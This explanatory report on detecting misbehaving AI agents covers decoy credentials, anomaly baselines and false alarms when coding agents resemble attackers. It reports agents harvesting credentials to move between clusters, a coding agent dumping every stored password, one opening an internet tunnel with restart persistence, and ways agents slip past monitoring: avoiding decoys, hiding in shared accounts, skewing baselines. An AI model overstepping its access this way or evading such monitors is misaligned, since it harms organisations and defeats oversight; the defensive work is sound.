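The results also have little to do with honeytokens. On all four models, the list of approved values raised far more alarms than the fake tools did. The fake credentials raised none in the standard tests, according to the description of the system, because the simulated agents never browsed the files that contained them. They did catch attacks designed to steal credentials. (Another passage of the paper says that on Llama 3.3 only the honeytoken layer went off, which contradicts both this description and the paper's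 own table.)

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs of ordinary tasks on GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested for them. The paper gives a probable upper limit of 0.79 percent for the true false-positive rate. But the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, and runs of the same task are likely to be similar. The same formula applied to 97 tasks gives an upper limit of about 3.8 percent. None of the tasks involved the broad file searches that make honeytokens hard to use with programming agents.

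Another design puts the traps in the surrounding network. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a paper from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, uses traps this way to catch agents that attack the network. Rassul and Rashid say that their own traps protect an agent from an attacker's instructions, while those in the network protect the network from an agent. They suggest using both, since an agent that never calls a fake tool may still connect to a fake server.

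### Decoys for other people's agents

A company can check its own agents' requests because it controls the account they use, but it can't check the requests of someone else's agent that breaks in. In July, the agents inside Hugging Face's network sent their requests to models at OpenAI, so a hook at Hugging Face would have had no requests to inspect. A defender has to detect outside agents with the same alarms used against people, such as a login with a fake key or a connection to a fake server.

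Agents seem to set these off very readily. Thinkst sells a decoy called Agent Provocateur, a web service that greets visiting agents and offers to help with their objectives. When an intruding agent exploring the network finds the service and starts a conversation, the service raises an alert. It then asks the agent what it plans to do next and which account it is running under. Thinkst reports that on its own test networks, agents running on a range of models fell for its decoys "100% of the time".

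That is a vendor's figure for its own product. The post gives neither the number of runs nor a description of the test networks, which Thinkst promised for a later post. A decoy is also easier to find in a small test network than among thousands of real servers. The agent's answers can be false even when the alarm is reliable. In one example, the agent made up an encryption key and gave it to the service.

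Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* gives a more specific result, also from a company that sells decoys. Tracebit ran ARTEX, a framework for attacks by AI agents, 59 times in an Amazon cloud environment. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. If the runs were independent, the true miss rate would probably be below about 5 percent. But they are not fully independent, because they used the same framework in the same kind of environment, and the result applies only to similar networks.

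These tests suggest that decoys may catch hostile agents sooner than they catch human intruders. An agent can try every credential it finds within minutes, and it has little reason to save one for later. At Hugging Face, the agents harvested credentials and used them to move between clusters, so a fake cloud key among the real ones might well have raised an alert on the Saturday. The alert would also have been easier to interpret than the separate signals that nobody connected in time.

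OpenAI could have detected when an agent read a decoy as well as when it used one, since it ran both the models and the network. If one of the stolen credentials on its agents' message board had been a decoy, it would have appeared in the context of each agent that read the post. A hook that checked for the decoy could then have linked sessions that otherwise had little in common. The decoys would have had to be outside the targets that the agents were assigned to attack, or ordinary test runs would have set them off too.

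Decoys can also waste an attacker's time. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* tested nine techniques for this, including slow password-recovery services and encrypted files that agents try to crack. Tracebit gave agents running on seven models limited access to a cloud environment and up to two hours to attack it. Every run included ordinary decoys, so the comparison measures what the new techniques added. Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the techniques cut attack success by up to 91 percent and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold.

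Results varied widely around the average, depending on the model. When Tracebit combined all the techniques, GPT-6 Astra spent nearly nine times as long and achieved fewer than half as many objectives. But when Tracebit used only a fake security report, Astra reached its first objective sooner than it had without the report. A SOC that relies on decoys to slow an attack should expect the delay to vary with the model.

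None of these tests measured how often an organisation's legitimate agents would trigger the decoys. The agents tested had orders to attack, so every contact with a decoy was a correct alert. An authorised agent taking an inventory of the network might also greet Agent Provocateur and answer its questions, which would set off a false alarm. A company that wants to monitor its own agents therefore can't assume that the high detection rates of Thinkst and Tracebit would apply to it.

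### Whether agents recognise decoys

Decoys lose some of their value if intruders can tell them from real credentials. People have tried to identify decoys for years. Gans cites a 2018 study that found 7,605 decoy computer systems on the internet.

He also explains why the problem is hard to avoid, using a model in which the intruder can check a key before using it. Suppose the intruder gains 90 from a genuine key and loses 10 if caught with a decoy. If a share *p* of the keys is genuine, using a key without checking it is worthwhile when 90 × *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is greater than 0.1. The defender wants as many decoys as possible while the intruder is still willing to try a key, so the best share of genuine keys is about one in ten.

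But this is also where a check is worth most to the intruder. Suppose the check is perfect and raises no alert:

| Share of genuine keys | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 (the intruder uses no key) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Checking whether a key is genuine helps an intruder little when few keys are genuine, because the check seldom finds one worth using, or when many are, because the intruder would do well without checking. The check is most useful when the intruder can't decide whether to try an unchecked key, which is exactly the position the defender wants the intruder to be in. If checking takes little enough effort, the defender may have to use fewer decoys among the keys that the intruder is willing to try.

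The argument fits a calculating intruder better than an agent that is only trying to finish its task. It also assumes that the intruder can check a key without setting off an alarm, which is harder when reading the decoy triggers one. In Anthropic's design, the hook blocks the request that contains the decoy, so the model never receives the string and can't judge whether it is genuine. The model might still suspect a file from its name or location before opening it.

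Tests of whether agents recognise decoys have given mixed results. Some attacks in the AgentShield study told the agent that a particular fake tool was a trap and not to use it. The agents still called fake tools 87 times across the four models. However, the warning came in an attacker's message, which the agents had reason to distrust. Models that call a tool with an openly malicious name also may not be typical of the strongest models now in use.

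In Tracebit's experiment, the fake security report labelled real targets as canaries, and some agents believed it and stopped early, although they could have exploited those targets. The red teamers in the Tularosa study were also less effective when they knew about the deception. For a defender who mainly wants to prevent harm, an agent that avoids everything that might be a decoy is a good outcome.

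An agent that avoids decoys is harder to detect because it raises no honeytoken alerts. Neither does an agent that does all its harm with data it is allowed to use. Gans shows that, under some conditions, making decoys easier to check for reduces the number that intruders trigger without reducing attacks on genuine resources. So a SOC that gets fewer honeytoken alerts after a new model comes out can't assume that its agents are behaving better.

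## Anomaly detection: comparing an agent with its usual behaviour

Anomaly detection looks for departures from an agent's usual behaviour, so it may catch a misbehaving agent that never touches a decoy. Security teams call it behaviour analytics when they apply it to a company's accounts and machines. They use it mainly against insiders, whose actions seldom match rules written for break-ins. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) explains that modelling insider threats directly isn't practical because they keep taking new forms, but a detector can model normal behaviour instead. Hugging Face's triage also starts with software that looks for anomalies.

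The method is attractive for AI agents too, because a defender doesn't have to predict how an agent will misbehave. SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Targets ‘Agentic’ Insider Risk With Expanded AI Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports that one vendor began offering baselines for AI agents in April. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post promoting training sessions by the security company Splunk, calls agents "a new entity type, not a new paradigm". But a baseline is useful only if the agent behaves consistently, and some agents are much less consistent than employees.

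### A clerk, an agent and 1,500 files

Behaviour-analytics software turns raw records into numbers called features, such as how many files a user opened in a day, how many machines they contacted and how much data left the network. After a few weeks it has a baseline, which is the usual value of each feature and how much it varies. It then compares each new day's values with the user's baseline and often with the values for colleagues in the same role. Some systems also flag new behaviour, such as the first time a person opens a particular database.

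The simplest score for a feature is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new value, μ is the mean of the past values, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from the mean. A z-score of 3 means the new value is three standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a company investigates any value with a z-score above 3.

Suppose a clerk opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. One day the clerk's account opens 1,500. The z-score is (1,500 − 40) / 10, or 146, and an analyst would want to investigate.

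The company also runs an agent that opens 20 files on days when it fixes software bugs and 2,000 on days when it audits the whole code base. It spends half its days on each task, so it opens a mean of 1,010 files a day, with a standard deviation of 990. If the agent opens 1,500 files, the z-score is (1,500 − 1,010) / 990, or about 0.5, which raises no alert. A day with 1,010 files would score zero, although the agent has never had such a day. The z-score works well when values cluster around their mean, but this agent's values are all far from it.

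A separate baseline for each type of task solves the problem. Suppose the counts vary a little around 20 and 2,000, with standard deviations of 5 and 200. This hardly changes the score for all days together, but the separate scores are very different:

| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score for 1,500 files | Files needed to exceed a z-score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 40 | 10 | 146 | More than 70 |
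| Agent, all days together | 1,010 | About 1,000 | 0.5 | More than about 4,000 |
| Agent, bug-fixing days | 20 | 5 | 296 | More than 35 |
| Agent, audit days | 2,000 | 200 | −2.5 | More than 2,600 |

A count of 1,500 files is now an obvious anomaly on a bug-fixing day but somewhat lower than usual on an audit day, perhaps because the audit ended early.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar benefit in a simulated company network with 200 people and about 415,000 logged events a day. The detectors had missed 39 cases of bulk data theft. A baseline for each combination of account, database table and hour of the day found 29 of them without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on the nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 sudden rises in data copying between sites. Canale designed the finer baselines after seeing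 which cases the detectors had missed, so they would probably do less well on thefts nobody had studied.

Finer baselines also need more data. If a team divides ninety days of history among ten types of task, it has an average of nine days for each, which is too few for a reliable standard deviation. The team also needs a label for each task, which should come from the system that assigns the work because the agent's own description is part of what the team is trying to check. Even then, an agent that misuses files during an audit may stay within the normal range for audits.

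### Scoring several features with an Isolation Forest

A day can be odd because of a combination of values that are each ordinary. The Isolation Forest, a widely used method for finding such combinations, builds many random decision trees from past observations. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a cut-off at random and splits the observations into those below and those above it. An unusual observation tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The score is:

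s(x, n) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n))

In this formula, x is the observation to be scored, such as one user's day, and n is the number of past observations used to build each tree. The number of splits that x passes through in one tree is h(x), and E(h(x)) is its average over all the trees. The last term, c(n), is the average number of splits to expect with n observations:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

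If a tree stops while m observations are still together, the method adds c(m) to h(x) to estimate the splits it skipped.

With 256 observations, c(n) is about 10.2. If the trees isolate a day after four splits on average, that day scores 2^(−4/10.2), or 0.76. A day that takes an average of 10.2 splits scores 0.5. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, and scores around 0.5 or lower are ordinary.

This method can also miss the agent's odd day when file counts are the only feature. If the agent has opened exactly 20 files on each of 128 days and 2,000 on each of another 128, a tree can make only one useful split, between the two groups. A day with 1,500 files falls into one of the groups and scores about 0.51, the same as every normal day. The forest needs another feature, such as the type of task or the number of folders the agent visited.

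The method is attractive mainly because it needs no examples of attacks, which few companies have. *Detecting Anomalous User Behavior Using an Extended Isolation Forest Algorithm* (Sun, Versteeg and colleagues, 2016) applied a version of it to a real company's data and could separate anomalous behaviour from users' baselines. But in the 2017 study, neural networks outperformed an Isolation Forest on CERT, a synthetic collection of employee records used to test insider-threat detectors.

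### What a good AUC leaves out

Studies of these detectors usually report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the alert threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores cases at random has an AUC of 0.5.

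Suppose two harmful sessions score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. These form six pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless session. The harmful session has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the sixth pair, the harmless session scores 0.7 and the harmful one 0.6, so an analyst who uses a threshold low enough to catch the second harmful session must also investigate a harmless one.

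AUC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but a SOC has to choose one and can investigate only a limited number of alerts. In Canale's simulation, behaviour baselines found 56 percent of attacks, with 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, they found 7 percent, and the Isolation Forest found 3 percent. Departures from normal were still useful as supporting evidence. When Canale combined signals about the same account or machine and gave less weight to frequent ones, the share of attacks found within the same limit rose to 49 percent.

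### Training on employees and testing on agents

If agents misbehave the way employees do, a detector trained on employees should work on agents with little change. Bipin Rimal tested this in thirteen experiments. In the central one, Rimal trained an Isolation Forest on 329,000 user-days of insider-threat data, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. When applied to records of AI agents' actions, the detector kept 97 percent of its detection power.

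A detector trained on employees' logins and files can't process an agent's tool calls directly, so Rimal converted both kinds of record into a common set of features. The experiments covered five domains and two models besides the Isolation Forest. The first was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sequences and gives a high anomaly score to those it reproduces badly. The second model groups similar behaviour and looks for behaviour that fits none of the groups.

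The result is surprising because insider-threat detectors often don't transfer well even between companies. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists insider-threat detection among the defences that don't generalise from one case to the next.

The 97 percent is a ratio, however, not the share of misbehaving agents that the forest caught. Rimal's other figures suggest that it is a ratio of AUCs, in which case an AUC of 0.70, for example, would fall to 0.68. Such a ratio also makes weak detectors look better than they are. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that did no better than guessing on agents would still "retain" 71 percent of an AUC of 0.70.

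On one set of benchmarks, the transferred detector did better than detectors trained on the benchmarks' own data, with a retention of 104.8 percent. These benchmarks record agents calling tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Training on human behaviour is unlikely to be better preparation for judging tool calls than training on tool calls, so the more likely explanation is that the benchmarks held too little data, or data too varied, to train a good detector.

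Rimal warns that detection models keep their blind spots when they are transferred to agents. One example is tool misuse, which is among the risks to agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. On synthetic records of tool misuse, the AUC was about 0.52, barely better than guessing, but on 500 agent sessions from the ATBench benchmark it was between 0.81 and 0.94. Rimal attributes the low figure to circularity in how the synthetic data were made. If the person generating the records gives misuse the same feature values as normal use, no detector can separate them, and the test result reflects that person's assumptions.

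The same caution applies to the higher figures. *ATBench* (2026) constructed its sessions to cover a list of risks and a pool of tools, and labelled each complete session safe or unsafe. Rimal calls these sessions real data, but they aren't logs from a company. The benchmark was designed to test monitors on finished sessions, and it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in use.

Zavrak's independent study, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), got weaker results on the same benchmark, ATBench. Zavrak trained four conventional classifiers on sessions labelled safe or unsafe, an advantage that anomaly detectors don't have, but their AUCs were only 0.73 to 0.78. At the threshold Zavrak used, the classifiers caught 60 to 65 percent of the unsafe sessions and flagged 21 to 31 percent of the safe ones. These figures don't contradict Rimal's, because Zavrak's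 sample covered every type of risk in the benchmark, while Rimal's range is for tool misuse. But they suggest that 0.94 is the upper end of what to expect.

Public data on human insiders has similar weaknesses. Flynt (2026) notes in *OrgForge-IT* that CERT contains no logs from identity systems and only a limited range of behaviour. Flynt cites another study in which existing detectors did almost perfectly on CERT but clearly worse on a more varied simulation. Rimal's experiments make it plausible that the same software can process both kinds of record, but they are weak evidence that it would find a misbehaving agent in a working company.

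### New tasks and new models

An agent may get a new kind of task every hour, whereas employees change jobs every few years. Zavrak measured how new tasks affect a detector, using a second benchmark with 80 tasks and about 4,400 sessions, most of them attacked. One version of the detector used only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the responses were. Its AUC was 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but fell to 0.64 when the test tasks were new. It had mostly learned which tools went with which task. Another version, which used the content of the tool calls and responses instead, had an AUC of 0.89 on new tasks.

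Novelty is a weak signal in networks where new things happen all the time. Canale applied the baselines to real login records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where legitimate users often connect to a machine for the first time, and the novelty alarms fired 32,000 times a day. In the simulation, combined signals found 70 percent of attacks that used new malicious programs, but only 5 percent once the company's machines also received 300 harmless new programs a day. Agents that write and run their own scripts could easily produce that many new programs.

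Changing an agent's model can alter its behaviour even if its tasks stay the same. Many companies rent their models over the internet, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a model without changing the address customers use to reach it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A customer's log might have shown the same agent, account and model name throughout.

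*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending an agent as soon as its model changes, discarding the old baseline, and building a new one before the agent returns to work. Otherwise, the monitor may raise alarms about harmless changes or give the company a false sense of security. A company can follow this rule only if the provider announces updates. But rebuilding a baseline is more practical for an agent than for a person, because the company can run the agent on hundreds of sample tasks in an afternoon instead of watching it for a month.

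Comparing agents that use the same model can help identify an unannounced update. If twenty of them change behaviour on the same morning, an update is a likely explanation, although a poisoned tool that they share could have the same effect. If only one changes, the cause is probably its task or something it has read.

A baseline can also be wrong from the start, because the software treats whatever happens during the learning period as normal. At OpenAI, a baseline learned in June for the package server would have included the notes that agents were already leaving there, so new posts in July might have looked routine. The METR and Redwood Research investigators later judged the server's use abnormal by inspecting its content, and would not have discovered this by comparing its use with the previous month's.

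### Many copies under one account

Behaviour analytics usually assigns one baseline to each account. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent under a single account, and each copy opens an average of 200 files a day with a standard deviation of 50. The account then averages 20,000 files a day. If the copies work independently, its standard deviation is 500 (50 × √100), because their variations partly cancel out.

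One copy then opens 1,000 more files than usual. Its z-score is 20 against its own baseline, but the account's z-score is only 1,000 / 500, or 2, which is below the company's threshold. With more copies, the anomaly becomes even harder to find. The problem is worse if the number of copies changes from day to day, because the account's total may vary by thousands of files for legitimate reasons.

The team can make the comparison that gives 20 only if each run has its own identifier, and a shared credential like the one for OpenAI's package server doesn't provide one.

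### Did the clerk do it or the clerk's agent?

Alerts are harder to interpret when an agent works under a person's account. If the clerk from the earlier example asks an AI assistant to summarise 1,500 old invoices overnight, the account's total rises from the usual 40 files to 1,540 and its z-score jumps to 150. An analyst then calls the clerk, who was asleep at the time. The alert correctly flags unusual activity on the account, even though the clerk's own file use was normal.

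If the assistant does this every other day, the software's baseline gradually adjusts to the new pattern. The account's daily count now alternates between 40 and 1,540 files, with a mean of 790 and a standard deviation of 750. Some months later the clerk, planning to leave for a competitor, copies 1,500 files on a day when the assistant is idle. The z-score is (1,540 − 790) / 750 = 1, so nobody investigates. Sharing the account has made the agent harder to monitor and has also ruined a baseline that worked well for the employee.

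The *i³ Threat Advisory* from DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, describes telling users' actions from their agents' as a key challenge, with serious consequences for audits and accountability. Sharad adds that even when analysts know an agent is responsible, they have no obviously correct baseline for its behaviour. Baselines for humans produce many false alarms, while those for conventional automation, which repeats the same steps, may miss real anomalies.

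Other records sometimes show whether the clerk or the assistant acted. For example, a sensor on the clerk's laptop may show that the assistant's program opened the files. A cloud service often records only the account and the request, so the analyst has to find the matching activity on the laptop or in the agent's transcript. If the agent ran on a provider's servers, the analyst may have neither.

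A more reliable solution is to give the agent its own identity and record the person it acts for. If the log also records the run, the task and the model version, the software can tell copies of the agent apart, compare similar tasks and start a new baseline after an update. Someone has to set this up before the agent starts work, because an analyst can't recover a missing identity from a list of file names.

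### Lost indicators and new records

Insider-threat programmes also use clues that have no equivalent in an agent. Flynt's simulated company includes a disgruntled employee who sends passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours. An investigator might combine such signs with a poor performance review or a recent resignation. According to an earlier survey cited by Homoliak and colleagues, detection cannot succeed without combining several kinds of evidence, including technical, psychological and organisational information.

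An agent can work at three in the morning because someone scheduled it then, and its tone may change because of a new prompt or model. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, observes that an agent "has no grudge, no debt, no resignation date". A SOC therefore loses some detection features, along with the personal context that helps analysts decide which anomalies deserve attention. For example, 1,500 downloads by someone who resigned yesterday are more worrying than the same number by someone preparing for an audit.

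These clues are unreliable for people too, so losing them matters less than it seems. Flynt's most dangerous simulated employee deliberately keeps a neutral tone, and most unhappy employees never steal anything.

However, agents can leave transcripts of their reasoning and tool calls, which no employee does. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses both for suspicious intent, policy violations and unusual behaviour. The service runs separately to avoid slowing the agent down, so it may flag an action after the agent has completed it. With a transcript, a monitor can compare an action with the agent's assigned task as well as its past behaviour. In the earlier example, it could detect that the agent opened 1,500 files while fixing a small bug, even if it had no history for that agent.

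### Are narrow agents easier to baseline than people?

Much of the difficulty described so far comes from agents that do many kinds of work. An agent that only processes expense claims could be far more regular than a human clerk, because it may follow the same steps thousands of times without holidays, moods or changes in responsibilities.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for this argument in *TraceAegis*. They built a detector that learns from an agent's past sessions which tools the agent uses, in what order and under what conditions. They tested it on two narrow agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchasing requests. The detector first checks the order of the tool calls and then whether the steps make sense together. The second check is meant to catch errors such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and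 throat department, even when the tool calls are in the normal order.

With the best of the five language models tested, the detector caught 289 of 300 abnormal sessions of the hospital agent. The published precision implies about 10 false alarms among 300 normal sessions, a false-positive rate of roughly 3 percent. This is a good result, but a hospital with thousands of normal sessions for each abnormal one would still get many false alarms. With the weakest model, the detector caught only 71 percent of abnormal purchasing sessions.

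Liu and colleagues also tested the detector at a technology company, on an agent that follows five fixed steps to look for software flaws. The company's testers planted 140 abnormal sequences, for instance by making the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. The detector found 132 of them.

It is less clear how regular agents are without such a fixed procedure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each. It scored how similar the order of tool calls was between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, where two five-step sequences that differ in one step score 0.8. The average was 0.87. The details that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69. When the instructions were ambiguous, the figures fell to 0.79 and 0.52. The runs were exact repetitions of short tasks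 with simulated tools, so real work should vary more. But the models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may be more consistent.

The order of an agent's tool calls is its most regular feature, but the attacks in Zavrak's main benchmark mostly kept that order and changed the content of the calls and responses. Yagubyan found that content also had the most harmless variation. When an attack changed only what the agent sent to a tool, such as a file path, one of Zavrak's detectors caught 37 percent of cases. Zavrak suggests that such a small change may fall within normal variation.

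The argument for narrow agents therefore holds when the agent's task restricts both the steps and their content, as it did for the hospital agent. But an operator who can describe normal behaviour that precisely can often enforce it. If an agent must always check its findings before writing a report, the software that runs it can block the report until the check is done, and no one has to investigate an alert. A baseline is still useful for the choices the operator leaves open. The agents in the July intrusion had far more freedom. They could write and run their own code, and their assignment was to find a way to attack a program. For agents like these, previous actions are little help in predicting the next legitimate one.

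## False alarms when ordinary agent work looks like an attack

Programming agents also have much of this freedom, and they use it in ways that security teams associate with break-ins. On developers' computers, legitimate agent work often looks like an attack, although the case for reusing the old methods depends on this being rare. A SOC that applies its existing rules to agents therefore has to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and what it will give up to reduce them.

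### How a coding agent sets off the rules

Suppose a developer asks an agent to test the login page of a web application. To run the test in a browser, the agent looks for a saved login, downloads and runs an installer for any program it lacks, encodes data to pass it between programs, and connects to a test server. An intruder trying to steal logins would do much the same.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes what happened on customers' Windows computers during one week in June. Sophos, a security company, counted the machines on which agents triggered rules that block an action. Rules against stealing credentials made up 56.2 percent of the total, and rules against running suspicious programs another 28.8 percent. Its examples include these:

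| What the agent did | Why a rule exists for it | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted logins saved in a browser | Thieves do this to take over accounts | Automating a browser session |
| Tried one built-in Windows tool after another to download a file | Intruders use tools that are already on the machine | Installing Python from its official site |
| Wrote a script to the folder of programs that start with Windows | Malware does this to survive a restart | Unclear, perhaps launching a file converter |

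In the Python case, OpenAI's Codex tried several versions of one command over ten minutes, and Sophos' software blocked each one. The agent then switched to a different tool. Sophos says that such switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

Some agent behavior resembles an attack only by coincidence. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to detect a text-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise their commands. Agents format some of their commands in a similar way, so Sophos has had to adjust the rule. Sophos doesn't report how many machines or agent sessions it observed, so its percentages show which rules agents trigger but not how often.

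*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why better behaviour-based rules may not help. It defines "behavioural twins" as two programs that behave identically but connect to different services, such as an agent that contacts a language model and an ordinary script that contacts a software registry. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both twins or neither.

The test ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one computer. A typical behavioural rule flagged any script-running program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. It caught 9 of the 12 agents but also flagged all three harmless counterparts to the agents and a routine software installation.

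Canale and Soulis wanted to find agents that a company hadn't approved, not agents that misbehave. But their argument also applies to misbehaviour, because a rule that flags reads of cloud keys can't distinguish an agent installing software from one stealing data.

### A thousand false alerts for ten real ones

Even a rule that seldom flags harmless work can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed this with Bayes' theorem. If H means that a session is harmful, N that it is harmless and A that it raises an alert, then:

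P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) / [P(H) × P(A | H) + P(N) × P(A | N)]

P(H) is the base rate, P(A | H) is the true-positive rate, and P(A | N) is the false-positive rate. The result, P(H | A), is the precision.

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts a day and 99,990 × 0.01, or about 1,000, false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 9.5 / 1,009.4, or 0.94 percent. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight hours a day to review them all.

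| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

To get equal numbers of true and false alerts, the company needs a false-positive rate of about 0.0095 percent, or one harmless session in 10,500. Catching more of the harmful sessions would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all ten but still flagged 1 percent of harmless sessions would have a precision of just under 1 percent.

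Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small network with two intrusions among 100,000 daily events. If one in 100,000 harmless events triggered a false alarm, and the detector caught 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms would be real. If one in 1,000 did, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms when about half were false. He based this on studies of power stations, ships and factories, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

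Ten harmful sessions in 100,000 is an assumption, but it isn't absurdly low. Anthropic's first search found that six of 141,006 runs, about four in 100,000, had entered real organisations' systems. Those runs were security tests in which the agents were supposed to attack something, so the rate in ordinary office work could be quite different. No published figure establishes that rate.

Moving even a small share of work to agents can also raise the false-positive rate of a rule that worked well before. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions a day, and a rule flags 0.01 percent of the harmless ones when people do all the work, or about 10 false alerts a day. Coding agents then take over 1,000 of those sessions, and the rule flags 5 percent of their harmless ones. False alerts rise to about 60 a day, and precision falls from 49 to 14 percent.

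The overall false-positive rate in this example is still only 0.06 percent, even though the rate among coding agents is 5 percent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for language-model agents, also notes that a detector can stay within its false-alarm limit on average while badly exceeding it for one group of tasks. A SOC should therefore measure the false-positive rate for coding agents separately before it relies on a vendor's average.

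### What security companies have counted

The most detailed field data come from Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, examined about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers. Around 73,000 of them, or 0.43 percent, were related to AI. These grew by 685 percent between February and June, which means that there were nearly eight times as many in June. (Fishbein also writes of an 18-fold rise in six months and doesn't explain how the two figures fit together.)

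Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three groups:

| Group | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise | 0.02% | 15 |

None of the real attacks was a compromise caused by a customer's own agent. Fishbein's examples include phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, so "AI-related" covers more than what agents do. The 0.02 percent therefore doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

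The 5.8 percent matters more to a SOC that wants to detect overreach. In one case, an agent that needed a single access token wrote every password in a Mac's credential store to a temporary file. Nobody had attacked the computer, but most employers would want to know what the agent did. If the SOC counts such alerts as true positives, the precision in Fishbein's data rises from 0.02 percent to almost 6 percent.

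Intezer has an interest in reporting a high noise figure because its product removes noise. It also classified the alerts itself, and it doesn't report how many agent sessions produced them. Without that number, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate per session that the formula requires.

Other companies' data also show many false alarms, but not in the same proportion. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that staff had tagged as involving AI. Harmless developer tools had caused 25 of them, 34 were genuine attacks, and the other 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Excluding the incidental cases, 42 percent were false alarms. That is far below Intezer's 94 percent, probably because many false alerts never become cases. Nearly all the genuine attacks used fake AI software to infect people's computers, so we can also learn little about misbehaving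 agents from this sample.

CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports that leads triggered by agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by people. A lead is a signal that one of its threat hunters may examine. Elsewhere CrowdStrike uses the same figure to compare the number of leads rather than their growth. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) also uses it this way and dates it to the first quarter of 2026. On either reading, agents add a great deal of work, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that work is wasted.

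False alarms can also obstruct the investigation of a real attack. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a Linux computer on which attackers had installed a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The computer's owner, a developer, asked Codex why the fans were so loud. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which quietened the fans but left the mining program running. Later, the developer asked Codex to look for suspicious activity and remove it.

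Both Codex and at least two groups of attackers ran commands that set off Huntress' alerts. Huntress' analysts had to work out who had run which command, partly by reading the agent's chat logs. An analyst who had dismissed all the alerts as harmless Codex activity would have missed the theft of the developer's credentials.

### The price of a quieter queue

A company can get rid of most of these alerts in an afternoon by exempting approved agents from its rules. In the example with 1,000 coding sessions, this removes about 50 of the 60 false alerts. But if coding agents are responsible for five of the ten harmful sessions, the SOC now detects an average of 4.75 harmful sessions a day instead of 9.5, and it misses all five by coding agents. Precision rises from 14 to 32 percent, so a manager who checks only precision will think the monitoring has improved.

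A case from July 2026 shows what the company could miss. According to Elastic, a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac sent a username and password to a temporary public web address and downloaded business figures from it. The session also opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet and installed a background task to keep the tunnel open after a restart. It had permission to skip many of the usual approval requests.

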